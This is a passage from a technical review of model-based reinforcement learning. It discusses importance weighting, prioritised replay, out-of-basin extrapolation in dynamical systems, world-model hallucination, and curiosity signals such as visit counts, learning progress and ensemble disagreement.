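Even this figure may be too high, because the formula treats records as independent. An agent that reaches square 10 visits it 2.5 times on average before it leaves for good, so the 3.6 expected records come from only about 1.4 separate arrivals. On a robot, the records from one arrival might be nearly identical. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adds an adjustment for correlated draws. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the usual formula depends on so many assumptions that it is hard to call even a reasonable approximation.

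The formula can also give worse data a better score. If a run never reaches square 10, it has no samples there to weight, so the calculation can include only the other ten squares. If each of those gets its expected number of visits, the effective sample size rises from 248 to about 478.

### When weights change the model

Weights make no difference to a model that estimates each square separately, because all records from one square get the same weight. They matter when a model uses the same parameters for several regions.

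Suppose that in the earlier two-region world, an action moves the agent 1 unit in region A and 3 units in region B, but the model can learn only one number for both. Region A has 95% of the visits and 10% of the states. Minimising the squared error on the agent's own data gives $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 3 = 1.1$, which is nearly right in A and badly wrong in B. Weighting all states equally gives $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.8$, which is nearly right in B and badly wrong in A, so reweighting only moves the error from one region to the other. A model with a separate number for each region would learn 1 and 3 under either weighting.

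Large neural networks often behave like the more flexible model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights influenced image classifiers early in training, but that the effect faded as long as the network could separate the training examples. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect, though it was unclear how large the penalty should be to produce the intended weighting. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed the effect mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading. It also found that when no boundary separates the classes, the outcome depends on whether the model has the right form.

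These results are about classification, but similar reasoning applies to a dynamics model in a world without randomness. Once a network predicts every stored transition exactly, the loss on each record is zero, and multiplying it by 761 still gives zero.

### Replaying some records more often

Instead of changing the weights, an agent can draw some records from its buffer more often. In prioritised experience replay, as *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, record $i$ has a priority $p_i$ and the agent draws it with probability

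$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

The priority is usually the size of the error in the agent's estimate of future reward. To correct for the uneven sampling, the method multiplies the loss by $(1/(N\,P(i)))^{\beta}$, up to a scaling factor. With $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete, so the network may learn faster from surprising records, but on average it minimises the same loss as with uniform sampling.

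Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, adapted the idea to world models. Their priority is

$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|L_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha},$$

where $v_i$ counts how often the agent has trained on the record and $L_i$ is the world model's loss on it. (Here $\beta$ sets how fast the first term shrinks.) With their settings, a new record starts at a priority of 100,000. The first term is 10,000 after one use, about 400 after ten and about 11 after twenty. This makes up for the lack of training on late records, which uniform sampling causes.

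In the main test of Curious Replay, a curious agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. The standard agent observed the ball for tens of thousands of steps, but its model still predicted the ball's behavior poorly. With Curious Replay, the agent interacted with the ball more than six times sooner. Using only one of the method's two terms took about four times as many steps as using both. On Crafter, a survival game in which each achievement opens up others, adding Curious Replay raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5 to 19.4.

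Curious Replay's benefit mostly disappeared when the environment did not change. Across 20 standard control tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 735 with Curious Replay and 740 without it, and the older DreamerV2 averaged 644 with it and 716 without it. A better model also changes where the agent goes, so the gains elsewhere may come partly from new data. The game scores therefore don't isolate the effect of better training on a fixed set of records.

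Kauvar and colleagues found the method relatively insensitive to its settings, but Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Simulus* that it needed extensive tuning. They use a simpler version that draws part of each batch uniformly and the rest according to the model's loss. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) ranks stored trajectories by reconstruction error, value error and return. This ranking consistently reduced the error of its dynamics model.

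A weighting scheme can also fall between equal weight per record and equal weight per state. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) scales the loss for each class of event by one over the square root of its frequency. Applied to the corridor's squares, this scaling would give 0.5% of the total weight to square 10, compared with 0.012% under uniform sampling and 9.1% under even weighting. The effective sample size would be about 12,800, compared with 248 under even weighting.

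### Assumptions that reach unvisited states

If the agent knows that the corridor's floor has the same slope everywhere, it can pool all 30,000 steps to estimate a single probability of moving inward, with a standard error of about 0.003. This estimate applies to square 10 even if the agent has never been there, and it is far more precise than one based on the usual three or four visits.

The pooled model's prediction for square 10 depends on the assumption that this square behaves like the others. If square 10 were level and its true probability were 0.5, the model would still predict 0.7 with the same small standard error, and the mistake would not show up in the data from the other squares.

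In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) worked out when such extrapolation succeeds in systems with several attractors. Each attractor has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to it. Without an outside push, a system never leaves its basin, so a recording that starts in one basin contains no states from another. Their experiments involve no agent, which makes the problem of unvisited states especially clear.

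One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, whose position $x$ and velocity $y$ change according to

$$\dot x = y, \qquad \dot y = -\tfrac12 y + x - \tfrac{1}{10}x^3.$$

Suppose a system's equations use the terms $y$, $x$ and $x^3$, and it settles at either $x \approx 3.16$ or $x \approx -3.16$, depending on where it starts. The starting states that lead to each resting point form its basin. Göring and colleagues proved that if a model is a weighted sum of known terms that include these three, one trajectory from one basin is generally enough to determine all the weights, and therefore the behaviour in both basins. If the model lacks $x^3$, it may be right only near its data, and in more complex systems it may not be right even there.

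The proof excludes trajectories that satisfy an algebraic equation made up of terms in the model. For example, if all the data lie on the circle $x^2+y^2=1$ and the model includes these terms, adding any multiple of $x^2+y^2-1$ to its prediction does not change the fit. The self-confirming controller had the same problem, because all its data satisfied $u + 0.2x = 0$.

Symmetry can help in a similar way. The Duffing equations stay the same if $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so an engineer who knows this can mirror every record from one basin to get a valid record from the other. The mirrored records would be wrong if one side of the real system were stiffer than the other.

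### One basin of attraction, two results

Göring and colleagues proved that, without such assumptions, fitting one basin perfectly guarantees nothing about the other. If a class of models is flexible enough to represent any smooth dynamics, infinitely many models in that class match the training basin exactly and are wrong elsewhere.

Göring and colleagues found the same failure in their experiments. They trained three common kinds of flexible model on four Duffing trajectories from one basin, 50 times each. The models reproduced that basin but did not generalise properly to the other. Adding more data from the same basin did not help, but using data from both basins quickly did. The researchers also continued training 20 networks that already modelled both basins well, using data from only one basin. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, although the error in the training basin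 hardly changed.

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, reported the opposite result for the same oscillator. They used a reservoir computer, a network with fixed random connections in which training adjusts only the output layer. A 75-node network trained on ten trajectories from one basin inferred that a second attractor existed and where it was. Given the first ten observations of a new trajectory, it also usually predicted correctly which attractor the trajectory would reach.

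The two results are compatible, partly because the theorem is about every model that fits the training basin, while Norton and colleagues tested only the models their training method produced. That method favours small output weights, which may favour simple dynamics, and the Duffing oscillator's second basin follows the same simple rule as the first. Norton and colleagues suggest this explanation but have not proved it, and they accept that the dynamics in one part of a state space do not generally determine the dynamics in another. The type of network is probably not the whole explanation, because they cite Göring's study among those in which typical reservoir computers struggled.

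The range of starting conditions in the training data also mattered. Norton and colleagues drew starting positions and velocities from a square around the origin. When each could range from $-10$ to 10, training on one basin worked about as well as training on both. With a range of $\pm 6$, the model still found the second attractor but made more mistakes far from the centre. With $\pm 4$, it predicted a false attractor near $x = 1.11$ and missed the real one.

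A rough energy calculation suggests why. The oscillator's energy is $\tfrac12 y^2 - \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac{1}{40}x^4$, which must be positive for it to cross the middle. Released at rest from $x = 10$, it starts with an energy of 200 and crosses the middle at least twice before friction traps it on one side. Released at rest from $x = 4$, it has an energy of $-1.6$ and never crosses. The wide range of starts therefore includes trajectories in the training basin that pass the position of the unseen attractor at high speed. The model had no data from the other basin, but it had data from the same positions at different speeds, so its task was closer to filling gaps between known states than to predicting an entirely unfamiliar region.

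Norton and colleagues also tried a pendulum that swings above three magnets, where the basins are finely interwoven. A reservoir computer trained on one basin predicted the correct magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the nearest magnet. So the method can work on systems other than the Duffing oscillator, although the pendulum needed 2,500 nodes and 100 trajectories.

Other researchers have since added more structure. *OrthoReg* (2026) combines known formula terms with a neural network and reports better performance across the Duffing oscillator's basins than similar hybrids with a standard penalty. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) extrapolates to parameter values outside the training range and derives bounds on how far such predictions are reliable.

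### Do large world models fill the gaps?

A large model trained on many environments might generalize well enough to predict states in a particular environment that were missing from its training data. But its predicted video can look convincing even when it is wrong. *MEND* (2026) defines such a hallucination as a predicted state that no action could produce or that the chosen action would not produce.

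Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks and trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them. They found three kinds of failure:

- The part of the model that compresses images, called the tokenizer, can misrepresent the scene, for example by replacing an unfamiliar maze layout with one from training.
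- The model can ignore the action and predict a plausible future regardless of what the agent does.
- A longer prediction can drift into impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They also built three detectors that need no extra training. One converts the predicted state into an image and back, and measures how much it changes. Another measures how much the prediction changes during the last steps of generation, and the third compares predictions made from different random noise. They divided each score by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes are harder to predict. All three scores tracked the actual prediction error closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value.

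The evidence that coverage causes the failures is weaker. Hansen and Wang tested how well different measures separate failures from sound predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their detectors scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes. The number of training frames from the same task scored only 0.60 and 0.53, respectively. Distance to the nearest examples did better, at 0.81 and 0.73, so the content of the data seems to matter more than the amount. The amount of motion alone scored 0.93 for diverging scenes, about the same as the detectors.

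Changing the sampling tests this more directly. Every task had 260 episodes, but their length ranged from 25 to 1,000 steps, so uniform sampling over frames drew the longest tasks 40 times as often as the shortest. Hansen and Wang continued training with every task sampled equally often. Using the new sampling for the tokenizer alone raised prediction quality on the 200 training tasks by 0.42 decibels, and using it for the dynamics model as well brought the gain to 0.88. The additional 0.46 decibels corresponds to about 10% less squared pixel error, a modest but useful gain from the same data. Sampling tasks equally does not change which states the model sees most within each task.

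On the ten tasks left out of training, the new sampling did not improve predictions. With or without it, predictions were about 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 new trajectories per task in several ways and trained the model further on each set. The table gives the results, including the agent's score when it planned with the model. An agent acting at random scored 0.118.

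| Added data | Prediction quality compared with repeating the last frame | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 dB | 0.276 |
| Agent takes no action | +0.7 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 dB | 0.228 |
| Curious agent | +3.0 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 dB | 0.362 |
| All of these | +4.0 dB | 0.390 |

A small amount of new data helped where resampling the old data did not. But better predictions did not always lead to better behaviour. After training on random actions, the model predicted far more accurately than before, yet the agent scored lower than with no new data. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

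Broad data from elsewhere did help with reconstructing unfamiliar scenes. Hansen and Wang's own tokenizer reconstructed images from the new tasks at 17.1 decibels. A publicly available tokenizer, trained on a much larger collection with no images from these tasks, reached 36.6 decibels, which is roughly 90 times less squared error. However, reconstructing an image does not require predicting what happens next, and they did not test whether the public tokenizer also improved predictions of the new dynamics.

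### Errors that coverage does not explain

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". *Understanding the limits of latent world models* gives counterexamples in much simpler environments. Its researchers trained two versions of LeWM on the same 200,000 transitions per environment, half from random behaviour and half from an expert. One version received the exact physical state and the other images.

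On cart-pole, the version with exact states predicted almost perfectly 30 steps ahead, so the data covered the environment well enough. The version with images had a velocity error of 10.2%, compared with 0.7% for exact states, and its controller earned a reward of 151, compared with 757. Both versions learned from the same trajectories, so uneven coverage cannot explain the difference. The controller also failed without images when the researchers scrambled the exact state with two layers of a reversible transformation, which loses no information. With one layer, it still solved the task.

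An agent can perform well despite such errors. TD-MPC2, another world model, solved tasks from images even when its predictions were poor. When it had to plan with its dynamics model alone, without its learned estimates of reward and value, its reward dropped sharply on two of the three tasks.

In almost every case, the models scored no better on trajectories from their own controllers than on random ones, which suggests that unfamiliar states were not the main problem. The exception was the image version of LeWM on a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target. Its score collapsed within a few steps on random trajectories but levelled off near 0.7 on trajectories from its own controller.

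These scores are hard to compare between the two sets of trajectories, because they measure error relative to how much the states vary:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true values}}.$$

A successful controller brings most episodes to similar states, which reduces the variance. For example, a squared error of 0.1 gives a score of 0.9 if the variance is 1, but 0.6 if it is 0.25. A model could therefore score lower on its own trajectories even if its predictions were just as accurate. Comparing prediction errors in physical units on both sets would show whether these models are more accurate in the states their controllers usually visit.

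## How can an agent tell where its model is untested?

An agent cannot use its own data to measure its model's error in states it has never visited, so it has to estimate where the model is untested from indirect signals. Researchers mostly use four: how often the agent has visited a state, how wrong the latest prediction was, how much the model has just improved, and how much several models disagree. Random noise can make some of these signals unreliable, and a model that is overconfident when it extrapolates can make others unreliable.

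The agent can compute visit counts and disagreement before it acts. Prediction error and improvement require the real next state, so they give no direct information about states the agent has never visited.

### A coin and a lever

Suppose a room contains two devices that the agent has never used. One flips a fair coin. The other is a lever that always switches on a lamp. For each device, the model estimates the probability of heads, or of the lamp coming on, as

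$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2},$$

where $n$ is the number of uses so far and $k$ is how many of them had that result. Both estimates start at 0.5. The lever is completely regular, and the agent only has to learn the rule. The coin will stay unpredictable however often the agent flips it, so a useful signal should soon stop drawing the agent to it.

### Visit counts and density estimates

The simplest signal is a bonus that shrinks as visits accumulate. A common form is

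$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The square root reflects the fact that the standard error of an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bonus measures the amount of data and ignores how hard the state is to learn, so the coin and the lever get the same bonus after the same number of uses.

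Exact counts are of little use when states are real numbers or images, because the agent almost never sees precisely the same state twice. A density model, which estimates how probable each state is in the data so far, can stand in for them. Suppose it gives a state probability $\rho$, and $\rho'$ after training on one more record of that state. If these were simple shares of $n$ records, they would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving for $N$ gives a pseudo-count:

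$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

Random network distillation (RND) measures how novel a state is without explicitly estimating a density over states. A fixed network with random weights converts each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the states the agent visits. The second network's error tends to be high for states unlike any it has trained on.

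These methods depend on which states they treat as similar, and a rough density estimate can miss errors. *MEND* found that a small share of image patches accounted for a disproportionate share of a world model's error. Its detector scored up to 0.80 at separating wrong predictions from sound ones, where guessing scores 0.5, and did better than a density estimate based on a single Gaussian.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

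Rewarding the agent for prediction error sends it to states where the model has predicted wrongly. The error can be the distance $\lVert \hat s' - s' \rVert$ between the predicted and actual next state, or the surprisal $-\log p(s'\mid s,a)$, which is large when the model gave the actual next state a low probability.

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, split the expected surprisal of an ideal learner into two parts. If $h$ is the agent's history and $\theta$ stands for the unknown dynamics, then

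$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s'\mid h)] = I(s';\theta\mid h) + H(s'\mid h,\theta).$$

The term $I$ is the information that the next state gives about the dynamics, and it shrinks as the agent learns. The term $H$ is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the dynamics perfectly. $H$ is zero for the lever and one bit for the coin. After 100 uses of each device, the expected surprisal is about 0.014 bits for the lever and 1.01 bits for the coin, so an agent rewarded for surprisal would keep flipping the coin.

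Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a screen that shows static. Every frame is unpredictable, so the reward for watching never runs out. This reward makes the screen an attractor, even though no force in the environment pulls the agent towards it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on with a remote control.

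In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several rewards in a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half show a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts at the edge of the random half and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives the final error on the left half, averaged over five runs.

| Agent's reward | Error on the regular half |
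|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND applied to the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random actions) | 2.35 |
| RND applied to the grid position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |

A model that predicted halfway between black and white for every pixel would have an error of $\sqrt{200}\times 0.5 \approx 7.07$. The agent rewarded for prediction error therefore learned essentially nothing about the regular half. RND did almost as badly when given the pixels, because every random pattern is new, but it worked well when given the position.

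The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain. Bhaskara and Wang point out that a count-based agent spreads its visits without regard to what its model can learn. But the random agent spent only 43% of its last 5,000 steps in the regular half, and its model was far more accurate than the count-based agent's. Some other feature of the count-based agent may have contributed.

### Learning progress

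Jürgen Schmidhuber identified this trap early and proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. In its simplest form, learning progress, which Yu and colleagues compared with their boredom reward, is

$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}},$$

where the two errors are those before and after an update. If the model cannot improve, the reward should disappear, whether the cause is noise or complete mastery.

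*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) used a second network to predict how wrong the dynamics model would be. The agent was rewarded by how much this predicted error fell after an update. It moved through a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly regular. The model's error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent concentrated on states where it could still learn.

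In the grid experiment, however, learning progress did worse than random actions. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the noise in a reward based on a single observation. Another reason may be that they measured both errors on the same transition, the one the model had just trained on. After each coin flip, the model raises the probability of the side that came up, so its prediction for that flip always improves, although the next flip is no easier to predict. After ten uses, this apparent progress averages 0.12 bits for the coin and 0.010 bits for the lever, so the reward is about 12 times larger for the coin.

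A fairer test measures progress on a new result, which brings the coin's average progress after ten uses down to only 0.004 bits. Hou and colleagues similarly train a second network to predict the typical error of the previous version of the dynamics model. The reward is this predicted error minus the current model's error on a new transition. Curiosity-Critic instead learns to predict the error left after an update and subtracts this estimate from the current error. Its agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the regular half.

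Progress can also be negative while the agent is learning. After the first coin flip, the model gives a higher probability to the side that came up, and its expected error on the next flip rises by 0.08 bits, even though the flip was informative. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) makes a similar objection about neural networks. A network's loss can stay flat or even rise while the network develops internally, and a reward based on the change in loss would then be zero or negative.

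Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no formula using only finitely many of a sequence model's predictions along the agent's path can correctly measure the information gained in every partly random environment.

### Ensemble disagreement

A single network tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike its training data, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). The usual alternative is to train several networks on the same data, starting from different random weights. Where data are plentiful, they should learn the same predictions. Where data are missing, their predictions depend more on their starting weights and tend to differ. With $K$ models $f_1,\dots,f_K$ and average prediction $\bar f$, the disagreement is

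$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\rVert^2.$$

Five models of the coin and the lever could start with guesses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with each guess counting as much as two observations. The model used so far is the one that starts at 0.5. As records accumulate, the guesses matter less, and all five models converge on the same estimate. For the coin, that estimate is 0.5, so all five indicate that the result is unpredictable.

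The table gives each signal's expected value at the next use after 0, 10 and 100 uses. The count bonus has $\beta = 1$, and the disagreement is the square root of $u$.

| Signal | Coin | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus | 1.00 → 0.30 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.30 → 0.10 |
| Prediction error (bits) | 1.00 → 1.06 → 1.01 | 1.00 → 0.13 → 0.014 |
| Progress on the same result (bits) | 0.42 → 0.12 → 0.014 | 0.42 → 0.010 → 0.0001 |
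| Progress on a new result (bits) | −0.08 → 0.004 → 0.0001 | 0.42 → 0.010 → 0.0001 |
| Disagreement | 0.32 → 0.05 → 0.006 | 0.32 → 0.05 → 0.006 |

If the agent has flipped the coin 100 times and never pulled the lever, the count bonus and the disagreement are higher for the lever, as they should be. The prediction error is almost the same for the two devices, and after a single pull of the lever it is higher for the coin.

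Disagreement is less robust to noise in practice. Hou and colleagues added an action to the mountain-car task that froze the car and produced random observations. Adding it reduced the share of the state space visited from 91% to 61% for an agent rewarded for disagreement, from 91% to 13% for one rewarded for prediction error in learned features, and from 77% to 67% for their own method. Their method lost the least, but with only five runs, its lead over disagreement in the noisy version could be due to chance. Part of each drop is unrelated to the reward, because an agent reaches no new states while the car is frozen.

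Models can also make the same wrong prediction. If five models of the sloping corridor all treat the slope as constant, their predictions for square 10 will agree even with no data from that square. Using different starting weights does not prevent errors that come from a shared assumption, architecture or training method.

### When imagination drifts back to familiar states

Many image-based world models compress what the agent sees into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predict the next latent state from it. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement can be misleading in such models. They studied the recurrent design used in the Dreamer systems on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task and a million environment steps per run.

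The researchers trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and measured their disagreement. For each run, they chose ten familiar starting states, where disagreement was lowest, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it was highest. From each state, they generated ten imagined sequences of 50 steps. They ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the real body positions with those decoded from the latent states.

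Disagreement stayed low throughout sequences from familiar states. It began high in sequences from unfamiliar states but quickly fell to the same level. Meanwhile, the error in body position grew in both. When the model received a real observation at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar states improved.

A two-dimensional map of the latent states suggests why. The imagined sequences that began in unfamiliar states moved towards regions well represented in the model's training data. The model thus has an attractor, which need not match any attractor in the environment. In contrast, an ensemble that predicted physical states directly made unstable predictions, and its members disagreed strongly. But that ensemble used another version of the running task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of latent states.

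A small calculation shows how the warning can disappear. Suppose an object really stays at position 10, but the model predicts that it moves 20% closer to zero at each step, and zero is in the middle of the training data. Let the disagreement be 5% of the imagined distance from zero. After $t$ steps,

$$\text{error} = 10\,(1-0.8^t), \qquad \text{disagreement} = 0.5\times 0.8^t.$$

Over ten steps, the error grows from 0 to 8.9, while the disagreement between the networks falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The later predictions start from predicted positions similar to those in the training data, where the networks agree, but the object is actually somewhere else.

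An agent could record the highest disagreement so far in the sequence instead of using only the current value. This would preserve the warning after an unfamiliar start, but it would not help with familiar starts, where Berger and colleagues found no high values.

The drift may also inflate predicted rewards. On sequences from 1,000 random starting states per run, the model systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. The familiar regions seem to be those where a trained agent performs well, so the model predicts high rewards for sequences that drift there. Berger and colleagues describe their map as qualitative evidence and have not explained the drift mathematically. The growing gap between error and disagreement is better supported, because they measured both directly.

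### Discarding doubtful imagined experience

*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses disagreement to decide which imagined sequences the policy should learn from. It defines a model's knowledge boundary as the edge of the region where the model's predictions are reliable. The agent, built on DreamerV3, earns a bonus for disagreement but also discards sequences that seem to go too far beyond the boundary.

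Disagreement normally rises along an imagined sequence, so the filter uses a separate threshold for each step $t$. It flags a state if

$$u_t > \mu_t + 2\sigma_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the running average and standard deviation of disagreement at that step. It discards a sequence if at least a quarter of its states are flagged, which leaves room for brief excursions into unfamiliar states.

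On a simulated motorway, the agent drove 502 metres on average after 100,000 training steps, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. Across six control tasks, it scored 608 on average, compared with 457 for DreamerV3 and 542 for the best other method. It also had the best score on four of five Atari games. On the motorway, the bonus and the filter each helped alone, and using both worked best. Five networks did better than three, but seven or ten did little better than five.

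The researchers chose control tasks and games on which DreamerV3 was relatively weak, so the average gain on other tasks may be smaller. They measured task performance but did not test whether the discarded sequences were the inaccurate ones. If disagreement falls as quickly as it does in *Biased Dreams*, a sequence could start in an unfamiliar state, become very inaccurate and still have too few flagged states to be discarded.

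The two studies also differ on how disagreement changes with imagined depth. Liu, Peng and colleagues found that it rose on all four of their benchmarks, whereas Berger and colleagues found that it stayed low or fell. The bonus may explain part of this, because it rewards the policy for moving towards states where the networks disagree. The networks also predicted different things. In *Biased Dreams* they predicted the next latent state, and in the other study they predicted a compressed version of the next observation. Measuring both disagreement and real error in the same agent, with and without the bonus, would help to explain the conflicting results.

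### Checking plausibility and reachability separately

A signal computed from the dynamics model can share the model's blind spots. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, bring in outside information by splitting each prediction into two questions. By Bayes' rule, for a given state and action,

$$p(s'\mid s,a) \propto p(s'\mid s)\; p(a\mid s,s').$$

The factor $p(s'\mid s)$ measures plausibility, or whether $s'$ could follow $s$ at all. A model can learn this from ordinary video, which is plentiful, without any record of actions. The factor $p(a\mid s,s')$ measures reachability, or whether this particular action would lead there. An inverse model estimates this factor by inferring the action from the states before and after it. The inverse model can often ignore most of the scene and use, for example, only the movement of a robot's arm.

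The method works in four steps:

1. A generator trained on video proposes several plausible future states.
2. The inverse model infers an action that would lead to each one.
3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each action.
4. The agent takes the action whose predicted result differs most from the proposed state, and both models train on the real outcome.

The order matters because the dynamics model is usually the least reliable part when data are scarce. If it came first, its errors would become inputs to the inverse model.

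On six simulated robot tasks with a budget of 200 samples, the method had the lowest prediction error of all the practical methods on every task. Its average error was 19.5, compared with 23.5 for model uncertainty, 24.3 for learning progress and 27.9 for RND. An inverse model that used the whole scene instead of only the relevant features had an error of 21.2, so it kept much of the advantage over the other signals. Liu, Feng and colleagues also report that the method needed about half as much data and improved the resulting policies by more than 22%.

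The method can detect errors in new scenes only if the part of the state that reveals the action is still familiar, as when a robot arm makes a familiar movement near an unfamiliar object. If the movement itself is new, the inverse model may infer the wrong action, so a large gap is no longer evidence that the dynamics model is wrong. The method is also slower than the other signals because each check runs three models.

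Noise could still be a problem. In the room with the coin, the generator might propose heads, and the inverse model would correctly infer that the agent should flip the coin. But no dynamics model can reliably predict heads, so the gap would never close. The researchers added floor tiles that changed colour at random, and the inverse model performed well with them. However, they used these noisy worlds only to test the models' accuracy, not to see which data the agent would choose.

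## How can an agent plan visits to states it would seldom reach by chance?

In the sloping corridor, an agent acting at random needs about 20,900 steps on average to reach square 10. With some control over its movement, it can get there in about 61. Suppose an outward push moves the agent outward with probability 0.55, an inward push moves it outward with probability 0.05, and otherwise it moves inward. Choosing between the two pushes at random gives the same 0.3 probability of an outward step as before, so the corridor is unchanged and only the agent's behaviour differs.

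### What steady pushing achieves

If the agent always pushes outward, the expected number of steps from square $k$ to square $k+1$ is

$$t_k = 1 + 0.45\,(t_{k-1}+t_k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad t_k = 10\left[1-\left(\tfrac{9}{11}\right)^{k+1}\right].$$

No stage takes more than ten steps on average, so the total wait grows roughly in proportion to the distance:

$$T_n = 10n - 45\left[1-\left(\tfrac{9}{11}\right)^{n}\right].$$

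| Target | Random actions | Outward pushes that work 55% of the time | Outward pushes that work 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 10 | 20,900 | 61 | 254 |
| Square 20 | 100 million | 156 | 2,788 |
| Square 40 | 2 quadrillion | 355 | 168,000 |

The last column shows a harder corridor, where the agent drifts inward even when it pushes outward. The wait there again grows exponentially, though much more slowly than under random actions. Planning avoids the exponential wait only if some course of action can overcome the drift.

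Constant pushing doesn't spread the data evenly either. In 30,000 steps, the agent would visit square 10 about 6,100 times and square 0 about 820 times, and it would never record an inward push. To learn the whole corridor, it has to choose destinations based on which data its model still lacks.

### How much an action would teach

Little and Sommer, whose random mazes appeared earlier, built their study around this choice. They measured an agent's ignorance by its missing information. If $p$ gives the true probabilities of the next state and $\hat p$ the model's, this is

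$$I_M = \sum_{s,a}\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\hat p(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

Every pair of state and action counts equally, however rarely the agent visits it, so this is an even measure of error.

An agent cannot compute $I_M$, because it doesn't know $p$. But it can estimate how much an action would reduce it. For each possible result $s^*$, the agent works out what its model would become if it recorded that result, written $\hat p_{+s^*}$. It measures how far the model would move and averages over the results, using the model's own probabilities:

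$$\text{PIG}(s,a) = \sum_{s^*}\hat p(s^*\mid s,a)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p_{+s^*}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

Little and Sommer call this the predicted information gain. They proved that it equals the expected fall in missing information if the agent starts with the right prior, meaning correct beliefs about which kinds of world are likely.

The coin and the lever from the previous section illustrate this guarantee. Before the first use, the model gives each result a probability of one half, and one observation would raise the probability of the observed result to two thirds. The predicted gain is therefore 0.082 bits for both devices. The first pull of the lever actually reduces the error by 0.415 bits, while the first flip of the coin increases it by 0.085 bits. The prediction is right on average over all the devices the agent considers possible, but not for each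 one. After ten uses, the predicted gain has dropped to about 0.004 bits for both devices, so the agent does not keep returning to the coin.

### The price of having to travel

Little and Sommer generated 200 worlds of each of their three kinds. In Dense Worlds, any action can lead to any state. In Mazes, movement is unreliable and portals lead back to a base room. In 1-2-3 Worlds, which are biased towards one state, one action always leads to the same state, another leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the last leads to one of three.

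Little and Sommer then compared two agents that both chose the option with the highest predicted gain. One could jump to any state before every action, which made this rule optimal. The other had to act from wherever it was. Their embodiment index measures the loss from being unable to jump, as the relative difference between the areas under the two agents' curves of missing information over time. An index of 2.59 means that the area was about 3.6 times as large for the agent that could not jump.

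| | Dense Worlds | Mazes | 1-2-3 Worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from being unable to jump | 0.02 | 2.59 | 1.27 |
| Greedy choice of the next action | No better than random | No better than random | Better than random |
| Planning ten steps ahead | Near the limit, like random actions | Largest improvement | Moderate improvement |
| Seeking rarely visited states | Worse than random | Better than random, far behind planning | Worse than random |

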